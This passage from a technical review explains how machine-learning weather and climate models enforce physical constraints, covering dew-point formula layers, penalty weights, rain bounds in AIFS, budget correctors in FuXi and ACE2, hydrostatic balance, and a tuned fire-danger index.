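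The ReLU has a drawback in training because it is flat for negative numbers. At $z = -0.4$ its gradient is zero, so even if the true deficit was 2 °C, this example does not push $z$ upwards. The softplus function, $\ln(1+e^{z})$, avoids the problem because it rises everywhere. *A Probabilistic U-Net Approach to Downscaling Climate Simulations* (2025) applies softplus to the difference between a day's highest and lowest temperature, so that the maximum never falls below the minimum. However, softplus output is always above zero, so a dew point layer that used it could approach saturation but not reach it. A deficit of 0.01 °C would require a $z$ of −4.6.

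A penalty can enforce the same rule less strictly. The weather generator in *Marginal Calibration Masks Generator Differences in Held-Out Evaluation of Multivariate Time Series* (2026) uses a soft constraint to penalize dew points above the air temperature, which makes them rarer but still possible.

### Which variables to derive

Zanetta and colleagues count ten possible pairs of derived variables, given two formulas and five variables, but two of these pairs cannot work. Temperature and relative humidity appear only in the first formula, and one equation cannot determine two unknowns. Pressure and mixing ratio have the same problem because they appear only in the second formula.

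The other eight pairs are mathematically equivalent, but in practice some of them greatly amplify errors. For example, the layer could derive the dew point from temperature and relative humidity. At 25 °C, lowering the humidity from 90 to 85% lowers the dew point by 0.9 °C, but lowering it from 25 to 20% lowers the dew point by 3.1 °C. The calculation also uses the logarithm of the humidity, which goes to minus infinity as the humidity approaches zero.

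Deriving pressure from the mixing ratio is worse, because the mixing ratio is then in the denominator:

$$P = e\left(1+\frac{622}{r}\right)$$

In cold mountain air at 900 hPa with a mixing ratio of 1 g/kg, an error of 0.1 g/kg in the mixing ratio shifts the pressure computed from it by 82 hPa. A network that predicts pressure directly is off by about 0.5 hPa on average. Zanetta and colleagues therefore had the network predict temperature, dew-point deficit and pressure, and computed relative humidity and mixing ratio from those. The remaining denominators, $b+T$, $b+T_d$ and $P-e$, are far from zero in real weather. An untrained network can output unrealistic values, but theirs started from the average of the training data, which keeps its first predictions in a safe range.

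A nonlinear layer can also make training harder. In another experiment, Beucler and colleagues used relative humidity to represent moisture in their cloud emulator. The budgets apply to the mass of water, so one layer converted humidity to water mass before the budget calculation and another converted the result back. The squared error was 93 for a plain network and about 150 for a network with the two conversion layers, whether or not it also enforced the budgets, so the conversion caused most of the loss in accuracy. One possible reason is again a small denominator. The conversion to relative humidity divides by the saturation vapour pressure, which is thousands of times smaller at −70 °C, high in the atmosphere, than at 25 °C.

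### Errors at the Swiss stations

The table gives the mean absolute errors of the four networks that Zanetta and colleagues compared.

| Method | Temperature (°C) | Dew point (°C) | Pressure (hPa) | Relative humidity (points) | Mixing ratio (g/kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 1.355 | 1.514 | 0.529 | 8.737 | 0.550 |
| Penalty | 1.343 | 1.501 | 0.530 | 8.722 | 0.539 |
| Formula layer | 1.340 | 1.517 | 0.527 | 8.677 | 0.547 |
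| Formula after training | 1.356 | 1.530 | 0.533 | 8.911 | 0.551 |

The differences are small, so enforcing consistency barely reduced accuracy. The loss could have been larger, because the forecasts with the lowest squared error are averages, which generally don't satisfy a nonlinear formula. But the humidity curve is nearly straight over the range of a typical error. In the worked example, dew points of 14 and 16 °C gave humidities that average 53.9%, 0.1 percentage points more than the humidity at a dew point of 15 °C.

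Applying the formula after training gave the largest average error for every variable. For relative humidity, as for the clouds, this is because that network never trained on humidity. Zanetta and colleagues tested for significant differences at each station and forecast hour. For relative humidity, the layer did significantly better than applying the formula after training in 57% of the tests and significantly worse in 2%. The penalty did best for the mixing ratio, where it was significantly better than the unconstrained network in 58% of the tests and significantly worse in 1%.

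### How strong to make the penalty

Zanetta and colleagues tried eleven values of the penalty weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 0.99999. The forecast error hardly changed up to $\alpha = 0.995$, the value they adopted, and rose beyond it. At 0.995, the penalty has 199 times the weight of the forecast error. In the cloud emulator, the squared error more than doubled when the penalty had 99 times the weight of the error term.

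The same weight can therefore be harmless in one network and damaging in another, because it acts on two quantities whose sizes depend on the units, the scaling and the difficulty of the task. Zanetta and colleagues divided each squared residual by the variance of the observed variable and let the network learn how to weight the five forecast errors, so their $\alpha$ has a different meaning from that of Beucler and colleagues. They also found that the effect of $\alpha$ depends on the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each training step. Developers must therefore tune the two together, which Zanetta and colleagues consider a drawback of the penalty.

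### Little data and an unseen summer

A formula rules out many impossible answers, so a network that uses one might need less data. Zanetta and colleagues retrained smaller versions of their networks on 20%, 5% and 1% of the data, with the smallest set holding roughly 200 examples per station. Errors grew for every network, but slightly less for the one with the formula layer. The unconstrained network violated the formulas more as the data shrank, while the layer kept the residual at zero. For a station with a short record, the layer offers consistent output and at best a small gain in accuracy.

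In a harder test, the researchers trained the networks without data from June, July and August, then tested them only on those months. Every network's errors rose with temperature, and the constrained networks did no better than the unconstrained one. The formulas could hardly have helped, because they relate the outputs to one another and not to the inputs. The Magnus formula holds at 35 °C, but the network can't use it to predict whether the station will reach 35 °C or only 31 °C.

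The evidence from cloud emulators is less consistent. Beucler, Rasp and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Conservation of Energy in Neural Network Emulators for Climate Modeling*, tested networks on an ocean planet whose surface was 4 °C warmer than in training. The squared error was 633 without a constraint, 567 with a constraint layer and 471 with a light penalty, which suggested that constraints improve a network's predictions in a new climate. In a fuller study, Beucler and colleagues (2021) cautioned that obeying conservation laws does not guarantee good results far outside the training data, for example in the tropics of a warmer climate. The 2019 gains were also small compared with the effect of warming, which multiplied the networks' squared errors by 2.8 to 4.1.

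### Forecasts that give a range of outcomes

The Swiss networks gave one value for each variable. Weather services also need ensembles, in which every member should be consistent. Drawing the variables separately does not ensure this. If the forecast temperature is 10 °C and the dew point 9.5 °C, each with a standard deviation of 1 °C, the dew point exceeds the temperature in 36% of independent draws. A formula layer solves the problem if the developer applies it to each member before any averaging.

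Miralles (2026), in *Efficient Analog-Initialized Latent Transport for Spatially Coherent Probabilistic Downscaling*, built such an ensemble for the Nordic countries. The system downscales a coarse global field, estimating local detail at a spacing of 2.5 km. For each member, it generates a temperature and then expresses humidity as a fraction of saturation at that temperature and pressure, so the physical limit on humidity depends on the member's own temperature. On 96 dates in 2025, the ensemble's humidity scored better than a single forecast's at all 12 levels, but this comparison does not separate the effect of the formula from the effect of using an ensemble.

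At three levels, the 99.8th percentile of humidity was still about 40 to 60% too high. A saturation limit cannot prevent this error, because air at 60% of saturation would reach only 90% if its vapour were overestimated by half.

Correcting a network's predictions can also make ensemble forecasts satisfy a formula exactly. In *End-to-End Probabilistic Framework for Learning with Hard Constraints*, Utkarsh, Maddix and colleagues (2025) have the network predict a distribution for all the variables and then project it onto the formula, which means moving each prediction to the nearest one that satisfies the formula. This corrector can use the predicted uncertainty to set how far each variable moves. They train the network with the projection in place to minimize the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares the whole forecast distribution with the value that occurred.

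Bekele and D'Oria (2026), in *SLP-ProbHard*, compared the two approaches on an artificial problem with linear formulas. Both satisfied the formulas exactly but spread probability differently over the outcomes consistent with them. Computing some variables from others gave a squared error 1.3% lower than the projection, but the projection gave a CRPS 1.2% lower. Its 90% intervals also contained more of the true values, 81% against 79%.

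The next experiment used simulated river discharge from a reanalysis for seven basins in northern Italy. Each target was a curve of seven flows, from the low flow that the river exceeds 95% of the time to the high flow that it exceeds 5% of the time. In the nonlinear version, each step between neighbouring flows equals the total range multiplied by that step's share of it.

| Method | CRPS | True values inside the 90% interval |
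|---|---|---|
| Steps computed from range and shares | 4.05 | 65% |
| Correction during training | 4.18 | 63% |
| Correction after training | 3.57 | 82% |

Here, unlike at the Swiss stations, the method that acted after training did best. This is probably because the network predicted all the variables, including the steps, before the correction changed them, whereas the Swiss network for the later calculation had trained on only three of its five variables. The result suggests that the disadvantage of the later calculation comes largely from leaving variables out of the loss, and less from its timing. However, the data set was small, with 532 curves for training and 112 for testing.

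Bekele and D'Oria computed some variables from others in two further versions of the same data. Their 90% intervals contained only 71% and 72% of the true values. All three sets of intervals were therefore too narrow, although every forecast obeyed the formula. Developers have to test whether the spread is realistic as well as whether the forecasts are consistent.

Limits need particular care in an ensemble because several members may fall exactly on a limit. If the network draws the dew point deficit from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 °C and a standard deviation of 1 °C, the ReLU turns every negative draw into zero, and 31% of the members are exactly saturated. This fraction is correct only if the air is saturated about 31% of the time in such conditions. In one of Bekele and D'Oria's artificial problems, neighbouring values were equal in 25.5% of cases. The ReLU method produced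 such ties in 20.8% of its draws and a projection in 39.6%. In another problem, where shares had to add up to one, the projection matched the frequency of zeros almost exactly, while the ReLU method produced too few zeros.

### Choosing a method

The formula layer is the best default when the formula holds in the data and the arithmetic is stable. It guarantees consistency, needs no penalty weight and trains the derived variables along with the others. It mostly adds design work, since developers have to choose which variables to derive, retrain the network and check the derived variables' errors separately. If those errors are too large, developers can give the derived variables more weight in the loss. If the conversion makes training difficult, as it did for relative humidity in the cloud emulator, they should compare the result with a network that lacks the layer.

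Calculating variables after training takes almost no computation and works with someone else's trained network. For example, a user who receives only temperature and dew point from a forecasting centre can compute relative humidity. For the Swiss stations, the average humidity error was 2.7% higher than with the layer, which many users would accept. But in the cloud emulator the error of a derived output could be several times larger, so the method suits variables that matter little or that depend on only a few well-predicted ones.

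A penalty is preferable when the formula holds only approximately in the data, or when solving it for any of the outputs would be numerically unstable. A penalty lets the network depart from the formula where the data do, but developers must tune the penalty's weight and accept some violations. In the Swiss study, these violations were most visible near the ends of the humidity range, where fog and very dry air occur.

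Developers can also combine a penalty, which can shape the network's own prediction, with a hard correction, which makes the delivered forecast satisfy the constraint exactly (*Hard conservation correctors can hide a degrading model when training autoregressive emulators*, 2026). Sharma (2026), in *Towards Physics-Constrained Rectified Flow for Climate Downscaling*, tested this combination on rain and wind over western Europe. One network trained with penalties for negative rain, a wrong rain total and diverging wind, and another without them. A correction after training removed negative rain and corrected the rain total for both networks. With equal training on three years of data, their CRPS values were 0.771 and 0.772, so the penalties brought no detectable gain.

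The experiment does not show whether penalties could help with better data. The coarse input covered one hour of rain and the detailed target covered 6 to 24 hours, so the two totals did not obey the formula that the penalty enforced. A sign error also made the wind penalty act on a quantity other than divergence.

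## Keeping variables within bounds and closing budgets

Correctors adjust a complete prediction. They work well for simple limits, such as keeping rainfall from going below zero, and for global totals, to which every grid cell contributes. The developer has to choose which variable to adjust, and a poor choice can disrupt training or distort the forecast.

### Bounding layers in AIFS

The last layer of AIFS keeps variables within physical limits. For rain, runoff, sunlight at the ground and atmospheric moisture, it applies the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Total cloud cover and soil moisture must lie between 0 and 1, so for these a function called HardTanh also replaces values above 1 with 1. Moldovan and colleagues treat convective rain as a fraction of total rain:

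$$\text{convective rain} = \mathrm{HardTanh}(z)\times \text{total rain}$$

Here $z$ is the raw output for convective rain. If total rain is 4 mm, a $z$ of 0.25 gives 1 mm of convective rain and a $z$ of 1.3 gives 4 mm, so convective rain can't exceed total rain. Snowfall is likewise a fraction of total rain, and low, medium and high cloud are fractions of total cloud.

The bounds also affect how developers scale the data. Before training, they usually subtract a variable's average and divide by its standard deviation. For rain, zero would then mean the average amount, and the ReLU would rule out anything drier. Moldovan and colleagues therefore only divide by the standard deviation for variables with a ReLU, so that zero still means no rain.

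### Why the bound reduces drizzle

Where no rain fell, the squared error of a forecast $\hat{y}$ is $\hat{y}^2$ and its gradient is $2\hat{y}$. A forecast of −0.1 mm has a gradient of −0.2, so training raises it. A forecast of 0.1 mm where 0.2 mm fell has the same gradient. The newsletter post *Physical Constraints in ML Weather Forecasting* explains that an impossible negative value and a real shortage of drizzle therefore both push the network towards more light rain.

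When the ReLU is applied during training, a raw output of −0.1 mm at a dry point becomes zero, so the forecast is correct and the gradient is zero. A raw output of +0.1 mm still has a gradient of 0.2, so training lowers it. Training at dry points can therefore only lower the raw output, and it stops doing so once the value is below zero.

Setting negative values to zero after training does not have this effect. ECMWF did this with the AIFS version that preceded the operational one, and that earlier version still forecast too much light rain. If the raw output at dry points scatters around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1 mm, setting the negative values to zero leaves drizzle at half of these points and raises the average from zero to 0.04 mm.

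Moldovan and colleagues tested the bound on total rain by retraining the new AIFS without it. They scored both versions for the summer of 2023 with the Stable Equitable Error in Probability Space (SEEPS), which measures how well a forecast sorts days into dry, light rain or heavy rain by local standards. Without the bound, the new model did about as well as the old one, so most of the improvement in rain forecasts came from the bound rather than from the extra data and other changes. Over the whole of 2023, the new model's rain forecasts with the bound were about as good as the old model's forecasts made one day closer to the event.

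The gain is mostly in dry weather and light rain. The old version of AIFS forecast far too many days with less than 1 mm of rain in Europe, while the new version forecasts only slightly more of them than ECMWF's physics-based model. Both versions forecast too few days with more than 10 mm. Moldovan and colleagues attribute this to blurring and the coarse grid, neither of which a lower limit of zero can change.

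### What lies behind the zeros

Moldovan and colleagues removed the final ReLU from the trained model and mapped the raw output to see what the network computes for dry places. The output was strongly negative over the Sahara and rose smoothly towards zero near areas of rain. It thus indicates how far a dry place is from having rain, although the training data contain only zeros for dry places.

The delivered forecast drops this information, and the next step of the rollout does not receive it, because AIFS does not use rain as an input. Losing it probably matters little for rain. *Physical Constraints in ML Weather Forecasting* argues that rain depends on large-scale conditions that the other variables still describe, but cautions against assuming the same for variables with a longer memory.

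The ReLU has the same drawback here as for the dew point deficit. If 5 mm of rain falls where the raw output is negative, training on that example does not raise the output. Moldovan and colleagues plan to test a "leaky" ReLU, which keeps a small slope for negative numbers so that training can correct such misses.

Bounding a variable also does not correct the distribution of its values within the bounds. Observed skies are most often either clear or overcast, but AIFS forecasts too many half-cloudy ones, even though these forecasts all lie between 0 and 1. This happens because minimising squared error favours averaging over possible outcomes.

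### A corrector in four steps

Sha, Schreck and colleagues (2025), in *Improving AI Weather Prediction Models Using Global Mass and Energy Conservation Schemes*, extended correction from single values to global budgets. They trained two versions of the forecasting network FuXi on ERA5 data with 1-degree grid spacing, one without a corrector and one with a corrector that makes four changes after each six-hour step.

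1. **Remove negative values.** It sets negative rain and negative moisture to zero.
2. **Conserve dry air.** It adds up the dry air in the forecast, $M_1$, and compares it with the amount at the start, $M_0$. If $q$ is the fraction of the air's mass that is water, the dry fraction is $1-q$, and the corrector changes $q$ so that
$$1-q^* = (1-q)\,\frac{M_0}{M_1}$$
3. **Close the water budget.** It multiplies the rain $P$ in every grid cell by the same factor $r$:
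$$P^* = rP, \qquad r = \frac{E_{\text{total}}-\Delta W_{\text{total}}}{P_{\text{total}}}$$
Here $E_{\text{total}}$ is the evaporation over the six hours, $\Delta W_{\text{total}}$ is the increase in the water held by the air, and $P_{\text{total}}$ is the raw rain, each summed over the globe.
4. **Close the energy budget.** It adds the net energy that entered through the top of the atmosphere and the surface to the starting energy, and divides the result by the energy of the forecast. This gives a factor $\gamma$. It then changes the temperature everywhere so that the total energy is multiplied by $\gamma$:
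$$T^* = \gamma T+\frac{\gamma-1}{C_p}\left(L_v q+\Phi_s+k\right)$$
The terms in brackets are the latent heat of the moisture, potential energy and kinetic energy, and $C_p$ is the heat capacity of air. The second term makes the temperature carry the change for all of them.

Sha and colleagues state that the steps must run in this order. The equations show that the dry-air step has to come early because it changes the moisture, which determines how much rain is needed to close the water budget and also contributes to the energy total. If the temperature change came first, the moisture change would unbalance the energy budget again. The last two steps appear mathematically interchangeable, because the energy equation does not include rain.

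### Rescaling rain in four grid cells

Step 3, precipitation rescaling, multiplies all raw rain by one global factor to close the water budget. The table shows this for a simplified planet with four cells of equal area. All amounts are in millimetres, and wind can carry water between cells.

| Cell | Water in the air, before and after | Evaporation | Raw rain | Corrected rain | True rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
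| A | 12.0, 12.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0 |
| B | 15.0, 15.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0 |
| C | 10.0, 10.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 40.0, 40.4 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.60 | 2.0 |
| Total | 77.0, 78.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.00 | 2.0 |

Evaporation adds 3.0 mm of water and 1.0 mm of it stays in the air, so 2.0 mm must fall as rain. The network predicted 2.5 mm, so $r = 2.0/2.5 = 0.8$. Scaling by $r$ keeps the dry cell dry, but the drizzle in cells A and B shrinks by only a fifth. It also introduces an error in cell D, where the raw forecast was exactly right.

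Rescaling a single forecast thus does little against drizzle. The correction helps through training, because Sha and colleagues compute the loss after applying it. In the example, the correction raises the sum of squared errors from 0.13 to 0.24. If the network learns to remove the false 0.3 mm in cell A, the error falls by 0.09 without the correction and by 0.18 with it, because the correction then also adds less error in cell D. The correction therefore roughly doubles the penalty for false drizzle. Such a loss also lets the raw rain total drift, as *Hard conservation correctors can hide a degrading model when training autoregressive emulators* found.

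### The height limit and early instability

Sha and colleagues change moisture only at pressures above 600 hPa, roughly the lowest 4 km of the atmosphere, because corrections higher up produced extreme values in the scaled data and disturbed training. In the uncorrected network, the total mass of dry air was typically off by about $10^{14}$ kg, or 0.002%. Suppose the corrector removed this error by adding 0.02 grams of water per kilogram of air at every height. Air near the ground with 10 grams per kilogram would end up with 10.02, while air high in the atmosphere with 0.01 grams would end up with 0.03, three times as much. If the error had the opposite sign, the high air would end up with −0.01 grams, which would undo the first step.

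Training was also occasionally unstable during the first few passes through the data, because an untrained network needs large corrections. Training the network briefly before adding the corrector avoids this problem. Early training is also partly why the energy step adjusts temperature rather than moisture. Heat makes up most of the atmosphere's energy, whereas changing the moisture might not free enough energy to close the budget when every variable is still far off.

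The corrector makes each epoch of single-step training take about 20% longer. Sha and colleagues advise against adding it to a trained network without further training. They recommend retraining from scratch or, failing that, fine-tuning.

### What the four steps gained

On forecasts for 2020 and 2021, the corrector cut the water budget's residual by a factor of at least a million and the energy budget's by a factor of about ten million. The dry-air residual fell by 80 to 95%, but not to zero, because the computer stored the numbers with only about seven significant digits.

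Rain forecasts improved most. The uncorrected network's SEEPS scores were about 20% worse than those of ECMWF's physics-based model on the first two days. The corrected network's scores were only slightly worse up to day 3 and 5 to 7% better after that. The corrected network also no longer forecast persistent drizzle in dry regions such as the South Pole and the coast of West Africa.

The corrector helped less with other variables. On day 10, both networks had errors roughly 5 to 8% lower than the physics-based model's, and about 10% lower for moisture at 850 hPa. Only part of this lead came from the corrector. The corrected network was ahead of the uncorrected one from about day 4. For radiation and surface heat, which the corrector does not change directly, it lowered the error by just 0.3 to 0.5%. It did not make the forecasts sharper or blurrier.

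ERA5 fails to close these budgets by about as much as the uncorrected network did, so the corrector enforces laws that the training data don't satisfy. This could have reduced accuracy, as it did for some rivers, but the global correction is spread over 65,160 grid cells, so the change in each is usually tiny compared with the forecast error.

Sha and colleagues compared a network with all four steps to one with none, so their experiment does not show which step improved the rain forecasts. They credit the water budget, but the first step removes negative rain during training, and in AIFS a similar bound reduced drizzle without any budget. *Physical Constraints in ML Weather Forecasting* suggests testing whether closing the budgets still helps once the bounds are in place.

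### The corrector in ACE2

The climate emulator in *ACE* (2023) had no corrector. Its global water budget was usually off by less than 0.1 mm a day but sometimes by 0.4 mm, compared with average rainfall of about 3 mm a day. Its dry air mass varied by up to 150 pascals of surface pressure, about 0.15% of the total.

The successor, which Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues (2024) describe in *ACE2*, conserves both exactly. For dry air, its corrector uses the surface pressure $p_s$, as *Examining Fast Radiatively Driven Responses Using Machine-Learning Weather Emulators* (2026) sets out:

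$$p_s'(t) = p_s(t) - \left\langle p_s^{\text{dry}}(t)-p_s^{\text{dry}}(t-1)\right\rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for a global average, and $p_s^{\text{dry}}$ is the surface pressure minus the weight of the water in the air. If a step adds an average of 0.2 hPa of dry air, the corrector subtracts 0.2 hPa from the surface pressure everywhere. The method suits ACE2 because its layers follow the terrain, and the surface pressure determines how much air they contain. Sha and colleagues' version of FuXi has fixed pressure levels, so its corrector has to change the moisture instead.

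ACE2 closes the water budget by multiplying precipitation by a factor. Rescaling evaporation would also close it, and Sha and colleagues consider the two equally effective. They chose precipitation because it is so unevenly distributed that a wrong factor raises the training loss more. The 2026 work on fast responses gives another reason. The ACE network was trained with each kind of rescaling and tested on how rain and evaporation respond to four times the present carbon dioxide. Neither version simulated the response correctly, and the one that rescaled evaporation got the sign wrong.

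ACE2 does not conserve energy. Watt-Meyer and colleagues explain that the energy budget is more complicated and that physics-based models have significant errors in it, including SHiELD, one of their two sources of training data.

ACE2 showed no instability and no drift in atmospheric moisture in a 1,000-year run that repeated the same year of sea surface temperatures. The older emulator's seasonal cycle had fluctuated unrealistically within 100 years. However, ACE2 also has more weights, a new loss function and a new way of choosing the final network, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the corrector. A closed budget did not ensure a realistic response to carbon dioxide. When Watt-Meyer and colleagues held carbon dioxide at its 1940 level but let the sea warm as observed, ACE2 lost much of the warming near the surface, though most of it should have remained.

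### Hydrostatic balance during training

Hydrostatic balance holds because the pressure at any height comes almost entirely from the weight of the air above. For the thickness of a layer, it gives

$$Z_2-Z_1=\frac{R}{g}\,\overline{T_v}\,\ln\frac{p_1}{p_2}$$

$Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are the heights at which the pressure is $p_1$ and $p_2$, $R$ is the gas constant of dry air and $g$ is gravity. $\overline{T_v}$ is the layer's average virtual temperature in kelvin (K), which is the temperature plus a small correction for moisture. Between 850 and 700 hPa, air at 280 K forms a layer 1,591 m thick, and each extra degree adds 5.7 m. Most networks predict heights and temperatures separately, so the two can be inconsistent.

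Subramaniam, Durran and colleagues (2025), in *Imposing the Fundamental Dynamical Constraint of Hydrostatic Balance*, first tried a formula layer. Their network predicted the heights, and the layer computed the virtual temperature level by level. They took the average of a layer as the mean of the values at its bottom and top, which gives

$$T_v(p_2) = 2\,\overline{T_v} - T_v(p_1)$$

This failed, partly because errors accumulated from one level to the next. If the network makes the lowest layer 10 m too thick, the layer's average temperature is 1.8 K too high and the temperature at its top is 3.5 K too high. The next level up is then 3.5 K too low even if the layer between them has the right thickness, the one above that is 3.5 K too high, and each layer adds its own errors. Averaging the temperatures at a layer's top and bottom is also crude when the network has only six levels from 850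 to 50 hPa. Even ERA5 does not satisfy the formula exactly on those levels.

They therefore added a penalty to the loss and fine-tuned a network that they had already trained without it. For a residual $r$ in kelvin, the penalty is

$$f(r)=\frac{(r/\alpha)^2}{1+e^{\,1-(r/\alpha)^2}}$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much imbalance is tolerable in each layer. At half of $\alpha$ the penalty is 0.08, a third of the plain square. At twice $\alpha$ it is 3.8, almost the full square of 4. The network can thus keep the small residuals that ERA5 also has, while large ones cost nearly as much as with an ordinary penalty. In the strictest of three versions, $\alpha$ ranged from 0.2 K near the ground to 1.9 K between 250 and 100 hPa.

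In tests on 2017 and 2018, forecasts of the heights of pressure surfaces improved from about day 7 onward. Stricter penalties generally gave better height forecasts, which suggests that the penalty itself helped, not just the additional training. At 850 hPa, the strictest version's height error reached 60 m about a day later in the forecast than the original network's. Wind forecasts improved less, and temperature and moisture forecasts at that level hardly changed.

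However, fine-tuning increased single-step errors in the heights of the 500 and 250 hPa surfaces, most of all in the version whose later forecasts were best. Developers who judged the penalty by the usual validation loss would therefore have rejected it. Subramaniam and colleagues suggest that the size of a one-step error matters less than whether it pushes the state out of balance.

They also compared ten-day forecasts of Hurricane Irma. The original network put a patch of strong wind northwest of the eye, where the pressure gradient was too weak to support it and the hydrostatic residual was large. The fine-tuned forecast lacked this patch and had stronger winds on the eastern side of the eye. Both forecasts placed the storm too far northeast.

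### Restoring balance without training

Many users can't retrain the network they have. For them, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training-free hydrostatic adjustment and limiters allow stable multi-year rollouts*, developed a corrector called HADRIAN. They tested it on FourCastNet 3 (FCN3), a network that makes ensemble forecasts on a fine global grid. Without correction, all 20 forecasts they ran from four starting dates in 2021 broke down numerically within two years, 18 of them in the first year.

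The hydrostatic residual gave early warning of breakdowns. Wang and colleagues took its root mean square over the globe and all layers, and set a threshold equivalent to 16 m of layer thickness, just above the highest value in ERA5 from 2000 to 2015. Every run crossed this threshold at least 58 days before breaking down, and typically 66 days before. At the crossing, the global average near-surface temperature was typically still within 0.1 K of ERA5. The imbalance was concentrated in the tropical lower stratosphere, between 100 and 50 hPa.

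HADRIAN leaves the forecast alone until the residual crosses the threshold. From then on it corrects every predicted state before the network receives it as input, in three stages:

- A wind limiter acts when the average wind at 50 hPa in the tropics becomes far stronger than in the reference years, and removes a tenth of the excess at each step.
- A surface limiter does the same for air temperatures near the ground that are outside the normal range for the latitude and season, but removes about half of the excess.
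- The hydrostatic adjustment keeps the predicted temperature and moisture and changes the heights of the pressure surfaces from 50 to 300 hPa. Each step moves them a tenth of the way towards balance and by no more than about 2.5 m.

The adjustment avoids the problems of the failed formula layer. Computing heights from temperatures means adding up layers, so a 1 K error in one layer shifts the heights by a few metres, without doubling or changing sign from level to level. The adjustment also targets the average residual in ERA5 for the place and season rather than zero, because the formula is inexact even for balanced air.

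All 20 runs corrected with HADRIAN completed two years, while none of the uncorrected runs did. Another 20 runs from 2023 gave the same result. Wang and colleagues then repeated the 2021 runs with parts of the corrector switched off.

| Stages in use | Runs that completed two years, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| All three | 20 |
| All except the surface limiter | 20 |
| All except the wind limiter | 8 |
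| All except the hydrostatic adjustment | 0 |
| Hydrostatic adjustment only | 9 |

The hydrostatic adjustment was necessary but not sufficient. Twelve of the 20 runs needed the wind limiter, which pulls the wind back towards the range of past years without using any physical law.

The corrected runs kept 93 to 94% of the variability that passing storms produce in ERA5, so the corrector did not keep them stable simply by damping the weather. The networks SFNO and Aurora, which are stable without correction, kept only 69 to 85%. Near the ground, the corrected runs were on average 0.14 K colder than ERA5 in the 2021 set and 0.44 K colder in the 2023 set.

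### Gains over days and over years

In forecasts of up to ten days, bounds on rain bring the clearest benefit, starting on the first day. Closing budgets matters less at this range. In the uncorrected FuXi, the budget residuals stayed close to those of ERA5 for all 15 days that Sha and colleagues examined. Its energy imbalance was on the order of $10^{16}$ watts, enough to warm the whole atmosphere by about 0.04 °C in six hours. That is negligible compared with the error of a daily forecast, but if its sign never changed, it would add up to about 60 °C in a year. The hydrostatic penalty showed a benefit only after a week. HADRIAN has no effect on ten-day forecasts, since no 2021 run crossed the threshold before day 37.

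In simulations of several years, constraints can make an otherwise unusable run usable. But they are not always needed for stability. Subramaniam and colleagues point to a network that simulated 1,000 years of the present climate without any, and SFNO and Aurora ran for ten years uncorrected. Stability also doesn't guarantee accurate daily forecasts. At day 5, ACE2's forecasts of temperature at 850 hPa were about half a day behind those of ECMWF's physics-based model and about a day and a half behind GraphCast's. Watt-Meyer and colleagues attribute this lag mainly to ACE2's network design.

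A correction also has to address the errors a model actually makes. Wang and colleagues adapted HADRIAN to five other networks and ran each once. It helped GraphCast, Aurora and AIFS, and kept GenCast realistic for about 20 months. FuXi lost the balance between wind and pressure as well as hydrostatic balance, and its air mass drifted. Restoring only hydrostatic balance made it depart from ERA5 sooner than with no correction. Pangu-Weather stopped reproducing the seasons, but its heights and temperatures fell together, so its hydrostatic residual stayed low and would never have triggered HADRIAN.

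Five further FCN3 runs with HADRIAN lasted 50 years, but there were no uncorrected runs to compare them with. The HADRIAN runs represent an unchanging climate, because FCN3 receives no sea surface temperatures and the limits come from 2000 to 2015. By 2023 to 2025, these runs were colder than the observed world.

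## Letting the network set the formula's coefficients

Formula layers and correctors normally use fixed coefficients. A more flexible design keeps the form of a formula but fits its coefficients to data, either once for a region or, with a neural network, separately for each place and time. It suits formulas whose form researchers trust more than their coefficients, such as fire indices and evaporation equations. This usually gives better results than fixed coefficients. But the fitted values can compensate for faults in the formula or the data, and then they no longer represent the quantities they are named after.

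### A fire index tuned on recorded fires

The ignition component, an index in the US National Fire-Danger Rating System, rates the probability that a burning ember landing in fine fuel will start a fire that firefighters have to put out. The index first computes intermediate quantities, such as the moisture of dead wood, from weather, slope and vegetation, and then combines them. Its coefficients come from laboratory and field experiments and may not suit every region. Rodrigues, Zadrozny and Watson (2022), in *Wildfire risk forecast*, therefore rewrote the index as a differentiable function, so that gradient descent could adjust its coefficients the way it adjusts a network's weights.

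The original index contains many steps of the form "if $X$ is below $A$, use $Y$, otherwise use $Z$". The result jumps at $A$, so the gradient gives no indication of which way to move the threshold. Rodrigues and colleagues replaced each jump with a smooth transition:

$$Y + (Z-Y)\,\sigma\big(\alpha(X-A)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ sets how steep it is. With $\alpha = 2$, the result is 12% of the way from $Y$ to $Z$ one unit below the threshold, 50% at the threshold and 88% one unit above it. The rewritten index therefore differs slightly from the official one near its thresholds.

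Other steps have gradients that become infinite or undefined. The index takes the square root of the rate of spread, and the slope of a square root is infinite at zero, so they capped the gradients. They also kept the exponent of a squared temperature fixed, because the gradient for that exponent contains the logarithm of the temperature, which is undefined when the temperature is negative, as it can be in Fahrenheit.

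Fires are so rare that a forecast of "no fire" everywhere would almost always be right. To avoid rewarding such a forecast, they trained the index on the extremal dependency index (EDI):

$$\mathrm{EDI}=\frac{\ln F-\ln H}{\ln F+\ln H}$$

$H$ is the share of fires that the index predicted, and $F$ is the share of fire-free cases in which it predicted a fire. An index that predicts 80% of fires and gives false alarms in 20% of fire-free cases scores 0.76. A perfect forecast scores 1 and a random one scores 0.

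Rodrigues and colleagues tuned the index on satellite records of burned areas from 2010 to 2015 and tested it on 2016 to 2020. They published maps of the scores but no regional averages. Tuning improved the index over most of Italy and much of California, including the Sierra Nevada and the Central Valley. It made the index worse in far southern California, where few fires occurred in the test years. In Texas the original index was close to random, and tuning improved it in some northern areas and made it worse in others. The weather data came from ERA5, so these scores show what the index could achieve with very good weather forecasts.

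A specialist can still follow the tuned index step by step and compare intermediate values, such as the moisture of dead wood, with measurements. The coefficients are harder to interpret because they differ between regions and no limits kept them within a plausible range during training. Rodrigues and colleagues planned to add limits and to ask fire experts what the changes meant. Recorded fires are also an imperfect measure of danger, because no fire is recorded when the weather is dangerous but nothing ignites. Some of the tuning may therefore reflect where people start fires.

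### Surface resistance in the evaporation equation

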